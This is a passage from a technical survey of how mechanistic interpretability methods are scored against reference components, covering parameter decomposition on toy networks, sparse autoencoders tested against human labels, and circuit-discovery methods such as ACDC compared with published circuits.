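Parameter decomposition is supposed to find the internal components themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that these components should be faithful, meaning that they sum to the original weights; minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input; and simple, meaning that each involves few layers and has low rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its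 output.

The pentagon network from the beginning shows what this means. Its first weight matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and column $i$ is the direction $f_i$ of feature $i$. It splits naturally into

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{5} f_i\,e_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Each component is a copy of $W$ with four of its columns set to zero. If only feature 3 is present, the other four components multiply it by zero, so removing them changes nothing. Standard matrix factorizations couldn't find these components, because they return at most two for a matrix of rank two.

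Braun and colleagues used these five matrices as the reference, calling them reasonable candidates for the network's mechanisms because they meet the three criteria. But the method they were testing optimizes for the same criteria. A good score therefore shows that the method finds components that meet the criteria, but it doesn't show that these are the right criteria.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It keeps only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The researcher has to choose how many to keep, and the results are sensitive to that choice. Each component is also as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory and compute.

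Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. Their method, SPD, trains small auxiliary networks to predict a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It then scales the subcomponents by random amounts:

$$W(m)=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad m_c\sim\text{Uniform}(g_c,1)$$

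A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between intact and absent. Training penalizes both changes in the network's output and high importance values. The total penalty is therefore lowest when a subcomponent is marked as unimportant only if removing any amount of it, along with any of the other unimportant subcomponents, barely changes the output.

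### How well the methods recovered the planted parts

Both papers report the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which here compares each column of $W$ with the same column of the best-matching component. They also report the ratio of the two columns' lengths, because a component's column can have the right direction but be too short.

| Toy network | Method | MMCS | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
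| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD improved on APD's component lengths, which were about 10% too short in the smaller network, while SPD's were almost exactly right. The similarities are harder to interpret. SPD had 20 subcomponents for the pentagon, and 20 random directions in a plane would already have an average similarity of about 0.98. The similarity score is more informative in ten dimensions, where even 400 random directions would average only about 0.8.

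A bigger problem is that both measures use one column at a time and ignore the rest of the component. A method that returned $W$ as its only component would score exactly 1 on both. (SPD can't do this, because its subcomponents have rank one and $W$ has rank two.) Like recall, these scores don't penalize a component for containing too much. The components themselves, which the papers plot, are better evidence. For the pentagon, five of SPD's subcomponents each had one of the five directions, and the other 15 were close to zero.

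Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. SPD found two subcomponents, both active on practically every input, though one might expect five components because five features pass through the matrix. APD failed on this network.

The geometry of the pentagon explains why two is the better answer. If the five directions have length 1, then

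$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\tfrac{2}{5}\,f_i f_i^\top$$

so it is possible to split the identity matrix into one piece per feature. But when only feature 1 is present, its own piece produces just 40% of the output. The remaining 60% comes from the overlap of feature 1 with the other four pieces. None of the five can be removed, so this split needs five active pieces where two would do.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

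The five-piece split fails VPD's requirement that the unimportant components can be switched off in any combination without changing the output, which Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. Switching them all off together isn't a sufficient test, because two components might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone does. Mechanistic faithfulness would count both as important.

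A weaker requirement would be that for every component one can switch off, some change to the original weights has the same effect. Parameter decomposition satisfies this automatically, because its components are parts of the weights and switching one off means subtracting it. It is stricter than the requirement, though, because the weight change that matches removing two components might not be the sum of the changes that match removing each one.

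Methods that imitate activations give no such guarantee. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It can learn to treat one input as a special case, even if the original layer handles that input like any other. According to a note in Transformer Circuits Thread, this can happen only if the input occurs repeatedly in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. The transcoder can then use one special-purpose latent instead of several general ones. Its output would be right, but that latent would correspond to nothing in the original network.

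### The compressed-computation dispute

The requirement matters for a toy network whose reference has changed since its introduction. Braun and colleagues trained it to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Each input $x_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and is usually zero, and the target is

$$y_i=x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

The network writes each input into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along its own fixed random direction, and reads the corresponding output along the same direction. The stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the 50 neurons only have to compute the ReLU part.

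A simple solution would give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50 functions. The trained network had a lower error than this and used several neurons for each function, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation. APD found the 100 components they hoped for, one per function. Each component included part of the matrix leading into the neurons and part of the matrix leading out.

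SPD gave the same result as APD for the input matrix, which it split into 100 subcomponents. But it split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and two colleagues, who had all worked on APD, concluded that APD's version of the output matrix was wrong and attributed the error to a bad choice of how many components to keep. With the single component as the reference, APD's recall for the output matrix alone fell from 100 out of 100 to 0 out of 1.

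I think the newer answer is more plausible, for the same reason as with the identity matrix. The functions share neurons, so if the output matrix had one piece per function, the pieces would overlap, and removing the unused ones would disturb the output. The final ReLU in the pentagon network removes most disturbances of this kind, but this network has no nonlinear step after the output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that some of APD's components partly handled a second function, and that SPD's subcomponents reproduced each neuron's contribution more closely.

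But they say they hadn't known beforehand which answer was right for the output matrix. They settled on one largely because SPD returned it, so SPD's success on this matrix is not an independent test. SPD's answer also depends on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, as APD had done. The higher reconstruction error indicated a problem with that setting.

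A more fundamental objection is that the network may not compute 100 functions at all. Braun and colleagues questioned whether this was computation in superposition, in which a network exploits the rarity of its inputs to compute more functions than it has neurons. They suspected that the solution depended too little on its inputs being rare, but couldn't settle the question. Bhagat and colleagues examined it in a 2025 post, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

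They argue that the neurons can reduce the error without computing any additional ReLU functions, by cancelling interference between the random directions, which are not quite perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two of these directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03, so each output picks up a little of every other input that is present. Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage over the simple solution shrank as they reduced this interference, which suggests that the advantage came from cancelling it.

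If they are right, the 100 subcomponents of the input matrix may still be a good decomposition. Because each input arrives along its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and few inputs are present at once, almost any input matrix, even a random one, could be split into one subcomponent per input, with only a few needed at a time. Finding 100 subcomponents shows that all 100 inputs reach the neurons, but it is little evidence about whether the neurons compute 100 functions from them. A method could therefore have perfect recall here even if the usual description of what it recovered were false.

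### Recovering only some of the parts

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) used the same network to test targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), a method that takes less compute. It looks only for the components that matter on inputs the researcher has chosen, and puts everything else into one large remainder for each weight matrix. On the chosen inputs, training shrinks the remainder by whatever amounts damage the output most, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On other inputs, the remainder stays intact.

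The other inputs are necessary because the chosen ones may use only a few directions in the network's activations. A decomposition fitted only to the chosen inputs would be unconstrained in the remaining directions, so removing one of its components could have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 inputs, tPD returned exactly three subcomponents for the input matrix, none of which became active on other inputs. tPD took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition. The reference was the 100 subcomponents that the full decomposition finds, so the experiment shows that the two methods agree but doesn't provide new evidence about what the network computes.

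### A language model without a reference

VPD, the successor to SPD, is the first of these methods to decompose all the attention and MLP weights of a language model. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of them matter for each token.

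VPD differs from SPD mainly in how it tests for unimportant subcomponents. SPD removes random amounts of them, while VPD also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Random trials might never include the few combinations that reveal a hidden dependence.

The researchers also had to add a penalty, because minimality alone doesn't always lead to the right components. They describe a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into these eight sums therefore needs only one active subcomponent per input, the same as a decomposition into the 64 circuits. The two decompositions score equally on minimality, but the one with eight sums recovers none of the planted circuits.

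The new penalty grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency. A subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens of a batch contributes in proportion to $n\log_2(1+n)$. Two subcomponents with 100 tokens each together contribute about 1,332, while a merged one with 200 tokens contributes about 1,530, so the penalty favours keeping them separate. Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty worked well enough in practice, but they aren't confident it is the best choice.

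This language model has no planted components, so the researchers cannot measure recall. They instead measure how well the subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour, expressed as the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text equally well. All subcomponents together, without the small remainder that VPD also allows, reach 82%. Random partial removal of the unimportant ones reduces this to 27%. Keeping every subcomponent with any importance whole and removing the rest gives 12%.

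The results under deliberate attack are mixed. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions had collapsed. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim full mechanistic faithfulness, and they describe good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

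Comparisons with other methods don't measure what share of the model's mechanisms VPD found either. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training objective. With matched objectives, VPD no longer had this clear advantage, although it still did better when evaluated on an objective it hadn't been trained for. So VPD may give a more compact description of this model.

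Vigouroux and Sharkey had no reference for language models either, but they could check whether their components correctly predicted the effects of edits. They applied tPD to a 12-layer model and two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". tPD returned 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines.

Removing those subcomponents erased both completions and barely changed the model's predictions on other text. This is in effect a completeness test, and the result suggests that the model had no backup mechanism able to restore the completions. When the researchers decomposed the model on the two lines alone, without other text or a remainder, removing the resulting subcomponents badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.

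They also took a subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas" and swapped the directions that the two write to, an edit that the method isn't trained to make possible. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most of its other predictions hardly changed. They tried this on only two pairs of subcomponents, and these short memorized phrases are easy cases, as they acknowledge. But if the decomposition merely imitated the model's outputs, there would be no particular reason to expect the swap to work.

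## Tests on real models against human labels

Ordinary models have no planted components, so researchers often use human labels as the reference. They choose properties that people recognise in the inputs and test whether some component tracks each one. Most of these scores are firing-level, because labels describe inputs rather than directions in the network.

The design goes back to Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for networks that process images. They collected images in which people had labelled individual pixels with concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the method as scoring a neuron against a concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard overlap again, here between sets of pixels. If a neuron is active on 300 pixels, the label "dog" covers 200, and 150 pixels are in both sets, then IoU is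 150/350, or 0.43. A neuron that scores low on every concept may respond to nothing coherent, or to something that the labels don't cover.

### Board games

In most settings it is hard to say what should be on the list of reference components. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this difficulty by studying two small transformers that predict moves in board games. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games with random legal moves. The models' only input is the moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. A short program can work out the board after every move, so the labels are exact. Chess has 768 labels (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours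 on 64 squares).

Coverage measures whether single latents track single properties. For each property $g$ in the set $G$, the researcher finds the latent that predicts it best and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\ g)$$

A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten fractions from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best.

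Board reconstruction scores the combined predictions of many latents. On 1,000 games, the researchers listed, for each property, every latent that predicted it with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any latent on that property's list fired, and computed F1 for the whole board. They selected latents by precision alone because a latent can reliably indicate a property even if it fires in only some of the positions that have it. For example, a latent for one castled position implies a king on g1, but does not fire in other positions with a king there. If ten such latents each covered a different tenth of the positions with a king on g1, each would have an F1 of only 0.18 for that property, but their combined predictions would be perfect.

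| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples and uses one weighted sum of the activations. The probes' scores show that the activations contain nearly all the information about the properties, and that it can be read from one direction per property. The SAEs also captured most of this information but apparently spread it over many latents, which would explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage.

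The coverage of 0.52 in Othello is also less impressive than it looks, because a latent that fired on every position would score nearly 0.4. Its recall would be 1 for every property, and its precision would average about a quarter because the average board holds about 34 discs. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can hold at once, so such a latent would score below 0.1.

The reconstruction score separates trained from random networks very clearly, unlike the automated interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues compared. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better than SAEs with 4,096 on both label-based scores, although they looked no better on the usual checks of sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations.

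### A supervised dictionary for one task

Language has no rulebook from which to compute the labels, so it is less clear which properties a good dictionary should contain. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore tested their labels on the network before using them to judge SAEs. They used the task from the previous section, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They labelled each sentence with three attributes: the name of the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

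From these labels they built a dictionary without training an SAE. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" at some place in the network is the average activation over sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[\,a\mid\text{recipient is Mary}\,]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

Each activation is approximately the overall average plus three such directions, one per attribute. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Anna}}$. If an attribute could not be read linearly from the activations, its directions would shrink to zero with enough data, and edits like this would do nothing.

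The edits worked. Makelov and colleagues compared each one with activation patching, which inserts the whole activation from a sentence that really has the other name, and the model predicted the same next word more than 80% of the time. (For the repeated name this says little, because the prediction often agreed without any edit.)

They then gave SAEs the same task. For each sentence, a search procedure chose up to a fixed number of latents to remove or add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the other sentence. This didn't require interpreting the latents, so an SAE could succeed even if it divided up the information differently from the labels. SAEs trained only on task sentences could change the order of the names by altering up to six latents, but could change the recipient only slightly. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more latents to have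 a noticeable effect, and did about as well as SAEs that were trained on task sentences but had random, frozen decoder directions.

The web-text SAEs did poorly, but Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned them thoroughly, and the task is a tiny part of what such an SAE has to represent. The task SAEs did clearly better than their frozen counterparts, so this editing test can detect whether an SAE has learned useful directions.

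Many latents could also be described by combinations of labels, such as "the recipient is one of these ten names" or "Mary is the recipient and comes first". In the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 for at least one such description often preserved much of the model's performance.

At one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the SAEs learned latents for many recipients and few repeated names. The directions for the recipients were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipients' share of the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A slightly stronger property can thus cause an SAE to miss another that matters to the network.

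The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of sentences, and the groups had no apparent meaning. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, the researchers showed that an SAE with many randomly placed latents can achieve a lower training loss than one with the two right latents, even with unlimited data.

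### Words that begin with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, which is an unambiguous label. In absorption, a latent for "dog" encodes "animal" in place of the "animal" latent on inputs about dogs, because that makes the dictionary sparser. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations, and found the SAE latent closest to each probe. Most of their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

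One SAE has a latent that appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent fires instead, one that otherwise seems to mean just the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but on "short" it is about five times as active as the first latent usually is. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent usually does.

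Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of its direction that lies along the probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the missing information about the first letter. Someone who looked only at the words on which the "starts with S" latent fires would have missed the gap.

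To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words that the probe gets right and on which all the main latents for the letter stay silent. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeded that of the next latent by at least 1.0 in the model's output scores. Then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\#\{\text{absorbed words}\}}{\#\{\text{words the probe gets right}\}}$$

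Suppose the probe gets 1,000 words right, the main latent misses 100 of them, and 40 of those meet the conditions. The absorption rate is then 4%, while recall on these words is 90%. The other 60 misses may have an ordinary cause, such as a firing threshold that is too high, or several latents may have absorbed the letter together. The formula doesn't count absorption by several latents, so the researchers consider their measure an underestimate.

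Chanin and colleagues don't count splitting as absorption. For example, one SAE has separate latents for words beginning with "L" and with "l", and a classifier that uses both does much better than one that uses either one alone. They treated an additional latent as another main latent for the letter whenever it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs. As in SynthSAEBench, SAEs with a higher L0 tended to have better recall but lower precision. Absorption can occur even when one property doesn't always imply the other. In a toy model where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

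The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved information about the letter to a later position, so switching off latents at the word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version without ablation, which counts a word as fully absorbed if the main latents don't fire and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. A companion score also includes cases in which the main latents fire too weakly. These scores don't depend on downstream effects, but they also don't show that the model uses what they measure. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts, while *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses first letters.

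No SAE in the 2024 study matched the probes at recognising first letters. Newer comparisons have had similar results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 result by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than logistic-regression probes, and the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) cites a similar one by Smith and colleagues. Probes have an advantage because they train on the same labels that determine the score, but they can't find a property that nobody thought to label. The comparisons therefore show that people who have labels should probably use a probe, but they don't measure how many of the model's own features an SAE finds.

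### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent that fires at the right times may still have no effect on the model's answers. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests for this effect using facts about things such as cities. Korznikov and colleagues took their editing test from RAVEL. It tries to change which country the model says Paris is in without changing which language the model says is spoken there.

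Success at changing the country roughly measures recall, because a set of components that leaves out part of the country information fails to change the answer. Success at preserving the other facts roughly measures precision, because a set that includes too much also changes other answers.

Copying all of the activations for "Tokyo" would always change the country and never preserve the language, so it would score about 0.5, the same as an edit that changes nothing. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.72 for a trained SAE, which is less than halfway from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1.

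RAVEL's labels list each attribute separately, but the network may compute one attribute partly from another. If the model infers the language of Paris partly from its country, editing only the country should sometimes change the language too. This would lower the method's score on RAVEL, even though the method had found the right component.

### Scoring text explanations

All the tests so far start from a fixed list of properties. Automated interpretability doesn't need one, because a language model writes a description of each neuron or latent. Bills and colleagues applied it in 2023 to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A second language model read each description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the correlation between predicted and real activations reached 0.8 for only about 1,000 neurons. They also point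 out that this score depends on the predicting model, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the description.

The final step compares two lists, one of where the neuron is active and one of where the description applies. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 earlier evaluation methods fit this scheme, and gave a small example of how the choice of score matters. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

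| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision and recall here are firing-level scores, with the description in place of the reference feature. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. For a neuron that fires on pets, precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Researchers commonly show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits, which measures only precision. Generating new inputs from the description and checking whether the neuron responds to them measures only recall.

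They turned this into two sanity checks. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A usable score should fall both times. They required a drop of at least 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

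| Score | Fell after labels were removed | Fell after labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity between the two lists, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because many neurons and latents rarely fire. If a neuron fires on 50 of 100,000 inputs, adding 50 wrong labels to a perfect description lowers accuracy by only 0.0005 but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

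Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a score good, but their other experiment supports the same conclusion. They used neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and precision alone 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Correlation dropped to 0.66 when half the sample came from the strongest activations.

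The automated interpretability scores in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison may have a similar weakness, since half of the 100 test passages activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of all passages, and its description fits those and another 1%. If the 50 inactive passages are random text, the description will wrongly fit only about 0.5 of them on average, so its expected accuracy is about 0.995 even though it is twice as broad as it should be.

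### The wrong labels for Othello

Even a sound score can mislead if the labels divide things up differently from the network. For example, the Othello model that Karvonen and colleagues used was first studied with labels that didn't fit. Li and colleagues, who trained the model, tested whether probes could tell from its activations if each square was empty, black or white. Non-linear probes did well and linear probes did poorly, so the information was there, but apparently not as simple directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that the model was tracking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes succeeded with those labels.

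The failure of the original linear probes follows from the arithmetic. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then

$$c=m\,t$$

A direction that represents $m$ matches the colour on Black's turns and is its opposite on White's. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ and $t$, but a linear probe can only add them.

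An SAE would do no better with these labels. Suppose that a square holds a black disc in 40% of positions and a white one in another 40%, regardless of whose turn it is. A latent that fires exactly when the disc is "mine" would have a precision and recall of 0.5 for the label "black", so its F1 would be 0.5. A useless latent that fires on every position would score 0.57. With the label "mine", the same two latents would score 1 and 0.57.

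Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE latents in both games also tended to represent the board relative to the player to move, so they used only activations from just before White's moves, where "white" and "mine" mean the same thing. This made their labels fit, but they could do it only because someone had already discovered the right way to describe the board.

Low recall against human labels therefore has several possible causes, and a linear probe helps distinguish some of them. In chess, probes for the same labels scored 0.98 and single latents 0.48, so the SAE was at fault, at least if it should have a latent for each piece on each square. When the probe fails too, as it did for black and white discs in Othello, the network may not represent the property, or may represent it in other terms. Relabelling the discs showed which explanation was right in Othello, but the right alternative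 labels are much harder to guess for ordinary language.

Makelov and colleagues accept that tests like theirs risk judging an SAE by attributes the network may not use. They reply that people choose these attributes because they want to understand and control the model in those terms. For example, if an SAE is supposed to provide a detector for deceptive behaviour, a latent that misses a tenth of the cases people would call deceptive falls short by that much, even if it perfectly matches one of the network's own categories.

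But even for such a purpose, scoring latents one at a time can understate how useful a dictionary is. Someone looking for the black discs can read the "mine" latents on Black's turns and the "theirs" latents on White's, and will find every black disc if those latents are accurate.

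## Tests against circuits published by researchers

A published circuit analysis identifies components inside a network and gives each one a role, whereas human labels describe the network's inputs. Researchers can therefore compare a method's output with the analysis part by part. But the analysis itself depends on interpretability methods and may contain mistakes.

### The indirect object identification circuit

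The best-known reference of this kind comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studies the task from earlier sections, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", and names it indirect object identification (IOI). The paper explains how the model does this task with 26 of its 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups.

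Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Previous-token heads and induction heads find the same repetition in two steps. Previous-token heads record at each token which token came before it, and induction heads use these records to locate the earlier "John". S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary name movers are disabled. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which were unexpected because they make the correct answer less likely.

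Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality (whether it contains nothing unnecessary). Completeness corresponds to recall and minimality to precision, but neither requires a reference.

The backup heads make completeness and minimality hard to test. Removing a backup head from the intact network changes little, so it would seem unnecessary in a test that removes one head at a time. Its contribution appears only after researchers remove the heads it stands in for. A circuit without backup heads could also match the intact network but diverge from it once the name movers are missing from both. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three tests supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

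Conmy and colleagues later rebuilt the circuit for their own tests and measured how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one. The difference was 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the full network. This difference is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right name, so the odds were roughly 26 to 1 and 61 to 1 respectively.

Later studies disagree on how many heads the reference contains. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that published it, gives 28 heads instead of 26. Haklay and colleagues used 18 heads in six groups, and a software toolkit from 2026 uses 15. A method that returned 15 heads found on all of these lists would have a recall of 0.54, 0.58, 0.83 or 1.00, depending on the list.

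### Turning a diagram into a list of edges

ACDC, the pruning method that Conmy and colleagues introduced, returns edges. To score it, they treated circuit discovery as classifying each edge of the network as inside or outside the published circuit. Wang and colleagues' diagram of the IOI circuit had arrows between groups of heads rather than individual heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever there was an arrow. They also added the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. The resulting IOI reference has 1,041 edges.

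An arrow from a group of four heads to a group of three becomes 12 edges under this rule. If only five of them carry anything useful, a method that finds exactly those five has a recall of 5/12 for this part of the circuit.

A second reference, for the greater-than task, required a more obvious compromise. In this task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The published circuit included all connections from earlier layers into part of the input of certain heads. Because these would have made up more than half of the reference, Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLP layers, which left 262 edges in the reference. In one run, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which were in the earlier analysis. Its precision was therefore 1, but its recall against the 262 edges was about 0.26.

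These are the areas under the ROC curve that Conmy and colleagues reported in 2023. The first three columns of scores use resample ablation:

| Published circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance | ACDC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep, and head importance ranks parts by a gradient estimate. ACDC ranked first on all three circuits, but with zero ablation it was barely better than chance on IOI. Miller and colleagues later showed that faithfulness scores also depend strongly on the choice of ablation. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the model's preference for the right name instead of its full output distribution, the IOI score with resample ablation fell from 0.87 to 0.59. Newer methods have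 outperformed ACDC, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Conmy and colleagues warned that the published circuits they used as references were not fully reliable. The researchers who reported those circuits had probably included unnecessary edges and missed more important ones, and had often described the limits of their understanding.

At a moderate setting, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the published IOI circuit, but missed the circuit's negative name movers. With a much lower threshold for keeping edges, it found them too, along with heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. Each unreported head counts as a false positive, even if it is important and the original analysis missed it.

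### A reference that proved partly wrong

The docstring circuit is more instructive because researchers found out which errors were ACDC's and which were in the published circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak had analysed a small four-layer model that writes documentation for Python functions and has to predict which argument the function lists next. They identified eight attention heads as part of the circuit. At one setting, ACDC returned six heads, five of which were among those eight.

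Two of the three heads it missed turned out not to matter on these prompts, and Heimersheim and Janiak had added them by hand. The third was a supporting head that ACDC did find when it kept more edges. The sixth head in ACDC's output was not on the original list, but Heimersheim and Janiak added it later because it improved the circuit's performance. Correcting the reference changes ACDC's scores a great deal:

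| Reference | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heads, as first published | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Seven heads, after the corrections | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The reference was less reliable for edges than for heads. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested which connections mattered most but had no software to test them. Conmy and colleagues tested them and found that the resulting 37-edge circuit gave higher scores on average to wrong argument names than to the right one, while the full model scored the right one higher. ACDC's own 34-edge circuit closely matched this reference and did about equally badly. Close agreement with the reference therefore didn't mean that ACDC had found a circuit that did the task, which is a reason for caution about the 0.98 in the table.

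### Full recovery of the behaviour, two thirds of the heads

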